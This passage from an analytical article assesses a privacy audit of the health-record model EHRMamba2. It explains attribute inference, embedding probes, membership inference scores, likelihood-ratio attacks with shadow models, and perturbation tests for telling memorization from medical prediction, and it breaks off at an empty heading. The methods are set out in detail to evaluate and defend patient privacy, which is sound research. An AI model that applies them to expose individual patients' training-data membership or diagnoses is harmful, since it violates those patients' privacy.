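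### Inferring an attribute and recalling it

Privacy researchers made this argument before anyone applied it to EHR foundation models. In an attribute inference attack, someone who knows part of a person's record uses a trained model to work out a missing attribute. Statisticians have long used a similar method, imputation, to fill gaps in data. It relies on patterns in other people's records and needs no access to the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared the two.

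One experiment tested a model trained on Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a pool in which about 28% were. With 5,000 similar records of their own, an attacker using imputation, which infers missing information from the data available, was right about 62% of the time. An attacker who could also query the model did no better, at 60%. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, while querying the model gave 33%.

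Jayaraman and Evans conclude that most such attacks are really imputation, and that people outside the training data face the same risk as people in it. Attackers learned about the population from the model, which helped those who knew little about it already. Jayaraman and Evans also agree with the computer scientist Graham Cormode that such knowledge should still count as a privacy risk if it lets someone guess more accurately about an individual.

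An expert panel set a different standard for judging synthetic data, the artificial records that researchers share in place of real ones. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) surveyed the specialists over three rounds for *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*. The panel agreed that a test for disclosed attributes is meaningful only for people in the dataset, and that accurate predictions about everyone else raise wider ethical questions. It recommended comparing predictions for people in the dataset with a baseline for people outside it. A gap between the two matters only if the predictions are also good. An AUROC of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members would be worrying, but 0.4 and 0.1 would not, since both are worse than guessing.

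The panel's rule is better for judging memorization, and T2 provides half the evidence it requires. The AUROCs at 50 codes are clearly better than guessing, but there is no figure for patients outside the training data to compare them with. Cormode's argument matters for a separate decision about whether to let an employer or insurer use such a model at all.

Averages can mislead here too. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) reports that attacks that use a model can beat imputation for highly vulnerable groups when the attacker's own data don't reflect the patterns within those groups. Even then, the attacker may be learning a pattern about the group from the model rather than a fact about one member.

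### Two flagged patients

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe two flagged patients to show the difference between a reasonable inference and a suspicious one. The first patient's lab results showed a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model generated an HIV diagnosis in more than 30% of the continuations. The group considers this sound medical reasoning because low CD8 counts are common in people with HIV.

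The conclusion is probably right, but HIV gradually destroys a different type of immune cell, CD4. According to the review *Elevation and persistence of CD8 T-cells in HIV infection*, CD8 counts are raised from the start of the infection and fall only in its late phase. *Hierarchy Low CD4+/CD8+ T-Cell Counts and IFN-γ Responses in HIV-1+ Individuals* did find low counts in HIV patients with active tuberculosis, with a median of 244 cells per microlitre against 659 in those without tuberculosis. A low count therefore fits advanced or complicated HIV, which an emergency hospital would see fairly often. The fact that the test was ordered may be a stronger clue than its result, because monitoring HIV is a common reason for ordering it.

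In step 2, the auditors deleted only the codes directly related to HIV, so a test that doctors often order for HIV patients stayed in the prompt.

The other patient was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged shortly afterwards. The model generated a diagnosis of alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues see no relevant cue in the prompt, so they count this as a failure. In T5, they change the patient's age and check whether the diagnosis still appears.

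But the prompt contains clues to alcohol abuse. Repeated falls are common in old age but much less so at 48, when a doctor would consider alcohol among other causes. A short emergency visit fits someone who needed a few hours to sober up. Age is also a clue, since the model's predictions of alcohol abuse drop for older patients.

About 6.7% of the patients had a substance abuse diagnosis, which is odds of roughly 1 to 14, while 31% is odds of about 1 to 2.2. For the details in the prompt to account for that difference, they would have to be about six times as common among patients with such a diagnosis as among the rest. (For alcohol alone, the starting figure is lower, so the multiple would have to be higher.) Such a ratio seems plausible for a middle-aged person who keeps falling, and anyone with access to MIMIC-IV could check by counting alcohol diagnoses among similar patients whom the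 model never saw. If the share is near 30%, the model has learned a pattern, but if it is near 7%, memorization becomes a serious possibility.

The prediction was also only one percentage point above the threshold, which is within the sampling error for a few hundred continuations. This result is a good reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the model remembered this patient.

### T3: reading diagnoses from embeddings

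T2 can't be run on models that only produce embeddings, so Tonekaboni and colleagues test these with a probe, a second, usually much simpler model that learns to predict something from the first model's internal numbers. They feed the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of each record into EHRMamba2, save the resulting embedding, and train the probe to predict from it whether the patient has a sensitive diagnosis, leaving EHRMamba2 unchanged. In one version, the probe learns from a separate group of patients, as an attacker with another hospital's data might. In the others, it learns from part of EHRMamba2's own training data.

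The classifiers did little better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.57. Access to more of the training data did not improve them, so the group concluded that EHRMamba2 passes T3.

If the probes had worked, their success would not necessarily have shown memorization. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat any successful probe as a sign of memorization, and consider it most worrying when a probe learns from outside patients and then succeeds on training patients. But a probe can only carry a pattern from one group of patients to another if both groups share it, which is generalization. Hospitals use embeddings because classifiers can predict diagnoses from them, so a useful model would tend to fail T3 unless the auditor also checked whether the probe did better on training patients than on held-out ones.

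### Did the model pass, or did the classifier fail?

The null result is hard to reconcile with T2, where ranking patients by EHRMamba2's continuations of 50-code prompts gave an AUROC of about 0.74. The embedding comes from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so a decent classifier should recover much of that signal.

Part of the gap may arise because the final embedding mainly helps predict the next code, whereas in T2 a diagnosis could appear dozens of codes later, after the model had updated its running summary many times. Some of the relevant information may be in parts of the model that the embedding leaves out.

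That can't account for how low the scores are. Half of the 36 reported AUROCs are 0.500 to three decimal places. A classifier that had learned a little, or was guessing at random, would give values scattered around 0.5, such as 0.497 or 0.512. An exact 0.500 is typical of a classifier that gives every patient the same score, which is a common failure with rare conditions because answering "no" for everyone is right about 94% of the time.

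T2 also provides a simple benchmark, since age alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 for mental health and 0.62 for substance abuse. The first EHRMamba added the patient's age to the medical codes it read, and if EHRMamba2 does the same, its embeddings should contain age too. Yet most of the probes for those two categories scored 0.500. They apparently failed to detect even the information that age provides, which suggests weak classifiers more than embeddings that protect sensitive information well.

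Other work suggests that such information can be recovered. Fallahpour and colleagues got their AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93 by applying a very simple classifier to the model's last internal state, but they also retrained the model for the task, which T3 does not allow. In Jayaraman and Evans's Texas experiment, an attacker with 50 records who could read the model's internal activations was right 50% of the time, against 33% for one who saw only its outputs. In the audit of EHRMamba2, by contrast, the model's internals seemed to reveal less than its outputs.

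### The check on synthetic data

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether T3 can detect memorization when it exists. They built a toy model that reads sequences of digits, with high digits rare, as some diagnoses are, and planted a rule in it. Whenever a sequence began with 0 and then 1, one number in the embedding was set to 1, and the model had to generate a 9, which stood for a rare and sensitive condition. For all other sequences, that number in the embedding stayed at 0.

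The probe found the planted signal. When trained on 20% of the data, it had an AUROC of 0.93, a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.86. With 1% of the data, the AUROC was still 0.88, but recall fell to 0.51, meaning the probe found only about half of the memorized sequences. The paper describes this result as identifying 74% of cases, but that figure is the accuracy, the share of all sequences that the probe labelled correctly.

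The signal in the synthetic check was an easy target because it had its own number in the embedding, was always exactly 0 or 1, and meant the same thing for every sequence. A real model that has memorized a patient probably spreads the information over many numbers, and may do so differently for each patient, so that a probe trained on some patients would learn nothing about the next. The synthetic check shows that the probing code works, but not that T3 would detect a memorized patient in EHRMamba2. In their position paper, Stibbe and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their own positive control, which had to learn random labels in training, and the toy model, which had its rule written in. Running T3 on a model like theirs, deliberately overtrained on 1,000 real records, would be a much harder check. An easier one would be to have the same probe predict the patient's age, and to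 distrust its other results if it couldn't.

### Unclear figures in the T3 results

The published results have errors that make them harder to interpret. The table's columns are labelled as a separate test group and 0.1%, 10% and 20% of the training data. But the text gives dataset sizes of 113,579 for the test group, 102,222 for 0.1% and 90,864 for 20%. The last two are 90% and 80% of the first, which would fit if the auditors had set aside 10% and 20% of the patients to train the probe. "0.1%" may be a mistake for the fraction 0.1, or 10%, but the table already has a 10% column.

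Some scores also seem to be in the wrong place. In the test column, almost every F1 value matches the AUPRC value to four decimal places. F1 combines precision and recall, while AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all possible cut-offs, so the two would rarely match this closely even once. Several AUPRC values are 0.000, although even a useless classifier should score about the base rate, which is 5% to 7% here.

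Tonekaboni and colleagues note that AUPRC and F1 generally decline as the probe gets more training data, and say this hints at "inconsistent memorization patterns". Because the columns may be mislabelled and the scores may be misplaced, it is better not to interpret the decline until someone reruns the test with the released code.

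## Testing whether a patient was in the training data

T1 to T3 measure what EHRMamba2 reveals about a patient's medical history. T4, the membership inference test, measures only whether someone who already holds a patient's record can tell that the model trained on it. That knowledge can do harm even if the model never discloses a diagnosis.

The harm from revealing that a patient was in the training data depends on who else is in it. Ben Glocker, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Ntumba of the college's news service that membership may reveal little when a model covers a broad population but a lot when it covers one disease or one hospital. His example is a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone doesn't show that someone has cancer. But if every patient in the training data had cancer,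 anyone who can match a person's blood test to that data learns that the person had it too. Someone who stole a laboratory's files, as in the breaches described earlier, would have the kind of record needed to do this.

De-identifying the training data does not protect against this test, because the attacker already knows whose record they have and only needs to learn whether the model was trained on it.

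The direct harm is smaller for EHRMamba2, because membership would show only that someone had been a patient at one Boston hospital, and an attacker who holds a long stretch of that hospital's record already knows this. T4 is more useful as a check for memorization. If a model has retained something about a patient because that patient was in its training data, it must process the patient's record at least slightly differently than if the patient had been left out, and a good enough membership test would detect the difference.

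### How T4 scores a record

Tonekaboni and colleagues took their scoring method from research on language models. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, wanted to tell whether a model had trained on a given text without having to train other models for comparison. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data is less likely to contain such words. Their score therefore averages over only the words with the lowest probabilities.

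For a medical record, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \ln p(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th code and $E$ is the set of codes with the lowest probabilities, for instance the lowest 20%, which worked best for Shi and colleagues. Take an invented record of ten codes. The model gives eight of them a probability of 0.3 or more, but it gives a rare infection 0.05 and an unusual drug 0.02. The score is the average of ln 0.05 and ln 0.02, or about −3.5. If training on this record had raised the two probabilities to 0.20 and 0.10, the score would be about −2.0. The attacker guesses that any record above some cut-off was in the training data.

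Shi and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.72 with this method across five language models, against 0.67 for averaging over every word. The 0.72 may overstate how well the method works, because their training texts were older Wikipedia pages and their unseen texts were pages about events from 2023 onwards. A model could give the newer pages lower probabilities just because the events were new.

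They also found that detection gets easier with longer texts and larger models, and harder as the training set grows. EHRMamba2 has a small training set, which should make detection easier, but the model is also small, which should make it harder.

### What the null result rules out

Tonekaboni and colleagues scored 10,000 records from the training and test groups, using 1,024 tokens of each. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that EHRMamba2 does not substantially reveal who was in its training data.

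The test gave the attacker up to 1,024 tokens of a patient's record, about 20 times the length of the longest prompt on the ladder, which has 50 codes. Patients in the first EHRMamba's training data averaged about 240 tokens each, so at most about a quarter of them could have had more than 1,024. If EHRMamba2's data are similar, the attacker usually had the entire record. An attacker who fails with that much information is unlikely to do better using the same method on a shorter extract.

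The sample is also large enough that a non-significant difference makes a large average leak unlikely. With 10,000 training records and 10,000 others, chance alone would typically move the AUROC about 0.004 away from 0.5, or about 0.006 with 5,000 of each. A true AUROC much above 0.52 is therefore unlikely, and the attack is barely better than guessing for a randomly chosen patient.

But a patient is not an average. Suppose the attack identifies 50 of 10,000 training patients perfectly, always scoring them above everyone outside the training data, and guesses at random for the other 9,950. The AUROC is

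$$0.005 \times 1 + 0.995 \times 0.5 = 0.5025.$$

That is 0.0025 above guessing, which is less than the ordinary sampling error, so the comparison in T4 could not have distinguished this model from one that exposed no patients.

Checking the highest scores would catch this case. If the 50 highest-scoring records all came from training patients, when only about 25 would by chance, the auditor would know something was wrong. Many researchers now use a version of this check and report the share of training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging a small share of other records, such as one in 1,000.

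*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that even this can miss an exposed person. It describes a contrived model that completely exposes one person by outputting 1 if their record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. Yet in a dataset of 50,000 records, the share of members that any attack correctly identifies can exceed the share of non-members it wrongly flags by at most one in 50,000. Adding more people to the dataset makes the model look more private, but the exposed person is no safer.

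Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that auditors should also evaluate membership inference for individuals. Under their rule, a model passes T4 if no prompt that reveals membership uniquely identifies a person. They consider membership alone a limited risk when the records are de-identified. The rule is strict for long prompts because 1,024 tokens of hospital history will almost always belong to only one patient, so a model would fail if any attack using that much of a record succeeded.

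### Comparing models trained with and without a patient

T4's score has another weakness, which a larger sample would not fix. Some records are hard to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. A patient with a rare disease may get a low score even after the model has memorized their record, while a patient with routine blood tests who was not in the training data gets a high one. A single cut-off for everyone then misses the first patient and wrongly flags the second.

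The likelihood-ratio attack, which Nicholas Carlini and five colleagues introduced in 2022, solves this by comparing each record only with itself. The attacker does the following:

1. Train many "shadow" models that imitate the target, including the patient's record in the training data of some and leaving it out of the rest.
2. Measure how much probability $p$ each shadow model gives to the correct answer for that record, and convert it to $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
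3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that had the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. Score the record on the target model and see which curve fits better.

The result is the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $s$, $\mu$ is its centre and $\sigma$ its spread. Here are two invented patients, with a spread of 0.5 for every curve:

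| | Patient with a rare disease | Patient with routine results |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the record | −4.0 (p ≈ 0.02) | 2.0 (p ≈ 0.88) |
| Average score with the record | −2.0 (p ≈ 0.12) | 2.1 (p ≈ 0.89) |
| Score on the target model | −2.2 (p ≈ 0.10) | 2.1 (p ≈ 0.89) |
| Likelihood ratio | about 600 | 1.02 |
| AUROC for this patient | 0.998 | 0.56 |

The target model gives the rare patient's correct answer a probability of only 0.10, but models trained without that patient's record give it about 0.02. With this comparison, the attacker can calculate that the observed score is about 600 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The routine patient's correct answer gets a far higher probability, but this is almost no evidence of membership because any model would predict those results well.

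The last row of the table uses a formula that Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, set out for a single person. When both curves have the same spread $\sigma$, as they do here, it simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. For the rare patient, the distance is 2 divided by about 0.71, or about 2.8, so the probability is 0.998 that a model trained with the patient's record scores it higher than a model trained without it. An auditor can calculate this probability for every patient and look at the worst cases instead of the average.

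The test requires many models. With only eight, four of which were trained on the patient's record, the two groups would separate perfectly by chance for one patient in 70, so about 140 of 10,000 patients would wrongly look completely exposed. Aerni and colleagues used 64 shadow models, and Jälkö and colleagues used up to 4,096 for their most careful estimates.

Shi and colleagues avoided comparison models because developers of large language models rarely release their training data, and training even one more such model costs too much. Neither reason applies strongly to EHRMamba2, a small model that other researchers can retrain. An auditor with a moderate computing budget could therefore run the likelihood-ratio attack on it, which would test individual risk much better than T4 does.

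### The *Nature* study of individual patients

Knolle, Menten and colleagues carried out this kind of patient-by-patient audit on medical models in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026. They attacked models based on seven datasets of real patients, including medical images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. One dataset held 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

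The attacks failed for much of the data, but for some patients they were almost always right, even where the average result was close to guessing. *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), from Moritz Knolle's university, the Technical University of Munich, reports that the team could link some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty. Earlier work on ordinary photographs had shown the same pattern. Jälkö and colleagues recount that Aerni's team could identify 99.9% of the models trained on a particular image, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while the average over all images was only 4%.

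The number of highly exposed patients rose substantially with model capacity, roughly how much detail a model can store. This result and Shi and colleagues' finding about large training sets support opposite predictions for Epic's Comet models, so it remains unclear whether the Comet models expose more patients than EHRMamba2 does.

#### Which patients were most exposed

Knolle and colleagues found that patients from groups with few members in a dataset faced disproportionately high risk. They grouped patients by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex and imaging protocol (how the hospital took the scan). Nature Asia's *Health sciences* (2026), the journal's press release, also lists people with rare diseases and those of whichever sex was less common in the data among those at higher risk.

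A plausible reason is that a model can predict a typical patient's result from thousands of similar patients, so adding or removing one record hardly changes the prediction. An unusual patient has few similar patients in the data, so their own record has more influence. The invented rare patient in the table above shows the same effect.

Whether a patient is unusual depends on the dataset. A woman may be typical in one dataset and in a small minority in another, and a patient can stand out because of scanner settings as well as physical traits. Knolle told Physics World that patients from under-represented minorities tend to be over-represented in the 1% of patients at greatest risk. Most patients from such a minority can still be outside that 1%. For example, if a group makes up 5% of a dataset and 15% of the top 1%, its members are three times as likely as the average patient to be in the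 top 1%, but 97% of them are not.

#### What the attacker needs

Georg Kaissis, one of the study's two senior authors, says an attacker needs three things. One is access to the model, for example through a hospital network. The others are the data point they want to test, perhaps from a cyberattack, and the computing equipment to run their own models based on the same type of data.

The second requirement limits the harm more than some of the publicity suggests. A membership attack only confirms that a record the attacker already has was in the training data. It can't fill in the rest of the record, although Nature Asia's release says these attacks can determine a patient's medical data and private information. The confirmation is useful only when the training set implies something that the record doesn't, as with Glocker's blood tests.

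TUM reports a hypothetical case from Knolle in which someone who had cancer years ago let researchers use their data. An attacker works out that the data helped to train a tumour model, and an insurer gets this information and raises the person's premiums without saying why. If the attacker's copy of the data is a scan with a visible tumour, the attacker learns little more from the model. If it is a later scan, it probably was not in the training data, so there is nothing to match. The scenario is most plausible for data like blood tests, which are distinctive enough to match but reveal little by themselves.

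These models were diagnostic classifiers, which take an input such as an X-ray and output the probability that it shows a condition such as pneumonia. They do not generate patient records as EHRMamba2 does, so the results cannot show how many people a generative model exposes. An attacker can get a probability for every code in a record from a generative model, which may help the attack, but the model also spreads its capacity over many predictions. Knolle and colleagues do not determine whether the same inequality exists for attacks other than membership inference. Knolle told Physics World that he plans to study generative models in healthcare next.

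### How far to trust the stronger attack

Jälkö and colleagues found a common flaw in this method that makes people look more exposed than they are. Auditors usually have a limited number of patients, so they draw the training set for every shadow model from the same pool. The sets overlap, which makes the models more alike than they would be if each were trained on new patients. As a result, the bell curves are too narrow and appear better separated than they should.

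If each model trains on half of the pool, as is common, the simplest correction doubles the variance of both curves. Without this correction, the distance in the AUROC formula is about 1.4 times too large, so a patient with a true AUROC of 0.76 would appear to have one of 0.84.

Jälkö and colleagues discuss the *Nature* paper but did not rerun its experiments. Even if this flaw affected the paper's results at full strength, it could hardly explain the most extreme cases, since an estimate of 0.999 would fall only to about 0.986. The bias matters more for patients with mid-range estimates, and therefore for any count of patients above a given level of risk.

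A real-world attacker also has to consider how likely membership was before the test. If one in ten people whose records the attacker holds was in the training data, a likelihood ratio of 600, like that of the patient above, raises the chance of membership from 10% to 98.5%. If only one in 1,000 was, the chance rises from 0.1% to about 38%, so an attacker who concluded that the patient was in the data would probably be wrong.

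*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and two colleagues, 2026) tested how much such conditions matter for LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, using 256 shadow models per experiment. The data were photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, none of them medical. On one standard set of photographs, the attack found 10.3% of training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Training the model with ordinary precautions against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) lowered that figure to 2.7%. Starting from a model already trained on other images brought it down to 0.5%. None of this made the model less accurate.

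They also required the attacker to choose the cut-off from the shadow models alone, since a real attacker cannot check it against the target model's training data. With that cut-off, for the model with precautions against overfitting, 91% of flagged images were in the training data when one in ten candidates was, and 67% were when one in 100 was. When they repeated the attack with new random choices, it flagged quite different images, although the ranking of images by risk was more stable. A single audit of this kind can therefore show that a model exposes someone, but it does not reliably identify who needs protection.

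These results lower the estimated risk to a typical person from a well-trained model. They do not contradict Knolle and colleagues, since most are again averages over a whole dataset, and an attack that finds 0.5% of members may be identifying the same kind of unusual person as the *Nature* study.

### Two studies that found little leakage

The best case for reassurance about generative models comes from *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues, February 2026), whose full title calls such models "privacy preserving". The researchers trained four generators on intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, which also supplied EHRMamba2's data, to produce artificial series of nine measures, including heart rate, blood pressure and glucose.

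In the study's scenario, a hospital publishes 20,000 artificial stays, and an attacker, who never queries the model, checks whether any of them are suspiciously close to a real patient's record. In some versions, the attacker also has real records from other patients, to see which patterns are common to everyone. With very small training sets, several attacks succeeded, especially against a generator called Diffusion-TS, whose artificial stays were much closer to its training patients than to other patients. Once the training set exceeded 500 stays, out of about 21,000 in the full set, no attack did better than chance.

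Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that such artificial data can count as anonymous under conditions that developers can check. This is good evidence about the average risk from publishing artificial data, which is what many hospitals would want a generator for. It is weaker evidence about EHRMamba2, because someone who can obtain a model's probability for a patient's exact record has a far more direct signal than someone who sees only the model's output.

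The 500-stay threshold is also an average. If a generator trained on 500 stays exposed one of them completely, the AUROC would rise by only 0.001. Some of the attacks were also weak. The team tested each attack by giving it the real training data instead of the artificial data, which should have made its task easy. Two attacks still did no better than chance on the time series once there were more than 250 records. Most of the others passed this test, so the overall result doesn't depend on the two failures, but Zhumagambetov and colleagues expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve.

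They found that, for the attacks that needed other patients' records, data from different American hospitals worked about as well as data from the hospital that had supplied the training set. An attacker may therefore not need that hospital's data to build a useful comparison, so it is risky to rely on Kaissis's third requirement to prevent attacks.

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about patients' coded records and was also trained on MIMIC-IV. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 that were not in that data. The simplest attack, which averages the model's log-probabilities over the whole answer, had an AUROC of 0.539. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identified 1.46% of the training pairs, compared with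 1% for guessing.

That is a small leak, but with 20,000 pairs it is too large to be chance unless many of the pairs come from the same few patients. It persisted when the team had ChatGPT paraphrase the questions and answers, with an AUROC of 0.540. Llemr may have retained the medical facts and not just the wording, which would be more worrying because a real attacker is unlikely to know the exact text. Alternatively, the training questions may have been a little easier. Running the same pairs through a version of the model without the clinical training would help separate the two explanations.

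Nemecek and colleagues also tried the score that Tonekaboni and colleagues used in T4. On Llemr, its AUROCs were 0.513 to 0.515, lower than those of the simple average. This suggests that T4 could easily be improved by also scoring the same 10,000 records by their average over all codes, though a test on a different kind of model can't show that T4 missed a leak in EHRMamba2. The first EHRMamba was slightly better at predicting the next token for its training patients than for others, so the average may reveal a small difference.

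Jebreel and Sánchez offer another check that takes little computation. In their experiments, the attack generally worked best on models with a high ratio of average penalty on unseen examples to average penalty on training examples. The ratio was about 10 for the most exposed model, 71 for the next most exposed, and below 2 for all those with precautions against overfitting. For Llemr, it is about 1.13, which fits the weak average leak. But because the ratio compares averages, it could stay near 1 even if a few patients were fully exposed. Nemecek and colleagues trained no shadow models, so their results leave the risks to individual patients as uncertain for Llemr as T4 does for EHRMamba2.

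## Telling memorization from good medical prediction

With prompts of 50 codes, T2 produced 387 correct flags. The model may have recalled those patients' records or made sound medical guesses, and its output looks the same either way. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed T5, the perturbation test, to distinguish between the two.

### How T5 works

The idea behind T5 is that a memorized fact belongs to one person, so the fact should disappear when the prompt no longer describes that person. The auditor does the following:

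1. Take a prompt from which the model generated a sensitive diagnosis in T2.
2. Change a detail that helps to identify the patient, such as age, ethnicity or a rare diagnosis code, and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Generate many continuations from the changed prompt and count how often the diagnosis appears.
4. If a small change makes the diagnosis much rarer, treat the original output as memorized. If the diagnosis keeps appearing, treat it as a general pattern.

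The paper doesn't specify how large a drop has to be. Any threshold needs to allow for chance, because with 300 continuations and a true rate of about 30%, the results for two ages can easily differ by 7 percentage points through sampling alone.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, uses the same reasoning, which it calls the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis. If a model has memorized a text, small errors in the prompt should make its continuation abruptly worse, whereas a model that relies on general understanding should get worse gradually. In the study's example, GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem got worse suddenly as errors accumulated, while its completions of a BBC text too recent to be in its training data got worse slowly. The contrast may be much weaker in health records, because a poem has only one correct next word, while a diagnosis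 can follow from many different medical histories.

### The hepatitis C and alcohol cases

Age is EHRMamba2's only demographic input, so it was the only detail Tonekaboni and colleagues changed. The paper's main examples are a patient with hepatitis C and a patient with alcohol abuse. The model had correctly predicted both diagnoses from ten codes. When the researchers replaced each patient's age with a nearby one, the model generated the diagnosis about as often as before. They conclude that it was relying on general trends. The model predicted alcohol abuse less often at older ages, which they attribute to a real link between age and drinking that it had learned.

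These are reasonable readings of two cases. The paper gives some other examples but doesn't report how many flagged patients passed, so T5 can't show how many of the 387 correct flags were recalled diagnoses and how many were inferred.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the test means. Its main text treats a diagnosis that disappears as a sign of memorization. An appendix says the opposite about the further examples: continued disclosure suggests memorization, and disappearance indicates generalization. The appendix may simply contain a slip, but both readings are possible, as this table shows:

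| | If the model learned a pattern | If the model memorized the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis disappears at another age | The disease is rarer at that age | Recall depended on the exact age |
| Diagnosis remains | The other codes suggest the disease at any age | The other codes are enough for recall |

### Age can change a prediction for medical reasons

Age alone helped to predict substance abuse in T2, so a good model should change its prediction when the auditor changes the age.

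Ten specialists in privacy and cryptography made the general point in a dispute over the US census. Other researchers had argued that the Census Bureau's new privacy protections might be inadequate because its data could still help someone predict a voter's ethnicity from their surname and address. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) replied with the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can conclude that he has a raised risk, but the studies that established the link did not violate his privacy. The prediction changes if "smoker" becomes "non-smoker", and the specialists argue this shows that it describes a relationship in the population and not a fact about Mr. S. In T5, the auditor would count the same change as evidence of memorization.

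Restricting T5 to small changes makes it much easier to tell memorization from medical prediction. The risk of alcohol abuse may well differ between ages 48 and 80, but hardly between 48 and 49. If the diagnosis appeared in 31% of continuations at 48 and in 5% at both 47 and 49, the difference would be very hard to explain medically. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that small changes should trigger the test, so a sharp spike at the patient's true age would be good evidence of memorization.

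### A memorized record can survive a changed age

The absence of a spike is much weaker evidence. In the first EHRMamba, Fallahpour and colleagues encoded age with sine functions whose settings the model adjusts during training. If one of them were sin(0.05 × age), it would give 0.68 for age 48, 0.64 for age 49 and −0.69 for age 78. Unless training produces functions that vary much faster, the model receives nearly the same input for neighbouring ages. If EHRMamba2 handles age in the same way, it would probably reproduce a record memorized at age 48 when given age 49 too, and the record would pass T5 as a general pattern.

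The patient's other codes also remain in the prompt, and an unusual sequence of codes can single out a patient even without their age.

Experiments on ordinary text support the idea that memorization doesn't depend on one exact detail. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten copies each of artificial 100-token passages into books and trained a language model on the books. They could then tell inserted passages from new ones with an AUROC of 0.90. When they replaced four tokens in each copy, so that the copies no longer matched, the AUROC fell only to 0.87. With about a third of the tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a passage inserted once. They varied the training copies, not the prompts, so this is indirect evidence about T5, but it suggests that changing a single number in a prompt is a mild disturbance.

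### The check on the toy model

Tonekaboni and colleagues checked T5 on their toy model from T3, whose planted rule produces a 9 whenever a sequence begins with 0 and then 1. They took one such sequence, replaced the 0 with each digit from 1 to 9 in turn, and generated 1,000 continuations of each version. The 9 appeared in every continuation of the original but in only 2.3% to 2.6% of the continuations of the altered versions.

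The drop was very clear, but the design guaranteed it, because the rule required the first digit to be 0 and the group changed that digit. In a real audit, nobody knows which details a memorized record depends on. If the toy rule had depended on the third and fourth digits, the 9 would have kept appearing and T5 would have missed the memorization.

The rule also isn't much like memorizing a patient. With the digit frequencies the paper gives, about one random sequence in ten would begin with 0, then 1. By the paper's own standard, a fact that holds for a tenth of the population is a general pattern, but the toy version of T5 labels it memorization.

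An auditor could run a much better check by taking the model that Stibbe and colleagues overtrained on 1,000 real patients, changing the ages in those patients' prompts, and seeing whether it still produced the rest of each record. If it did, a pass on T5 would mean very little.

### Training with and without the patient

Memorization can be defined more strictly as whatever training on a patient's own record adds to a model's predictions about that patient. To measure it, the auditor changes the training data rather than the prompt, and so doesn't have to guess which details matter. If the model predicts the patient's diagnosis equally well without having trained on their record, the prediction comes from general medical knowledge.

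Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted this definition to language models from earlier work on classifiers. They compare it to psychologists' distinction between memory for particular events and memory for general knowledge. For a training record $x$, the amount of memorization is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i:\, x \in S_i} M(f_i, x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i:\, x \notin S_i} M(f_i, x),$$

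where $S_i$ is the training set of model $f_i$ and $M$ measures how well the model predicts the record. Suppose that models trained with a patient's record generate an HIV diagnosis in 33% of continuations, and models trained without it do so in 31%. Only 2 points are memorization. If the second figure were 4%, memorization would account for 29 points. The likelihood-ratio attack in the previous section uses the same comparison to detect membership.

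The measure gives sensible results on text. Zhang and colleagues applied it to news articles, using the share of next tokens that models predicted correctly. Two near-identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04, because models could learn their shared template from other notices. A report on the suspension of a Texas student scored 0.28, and a soup recipe with a list of ingredients scored 0.58. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

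### What the strict measure costs

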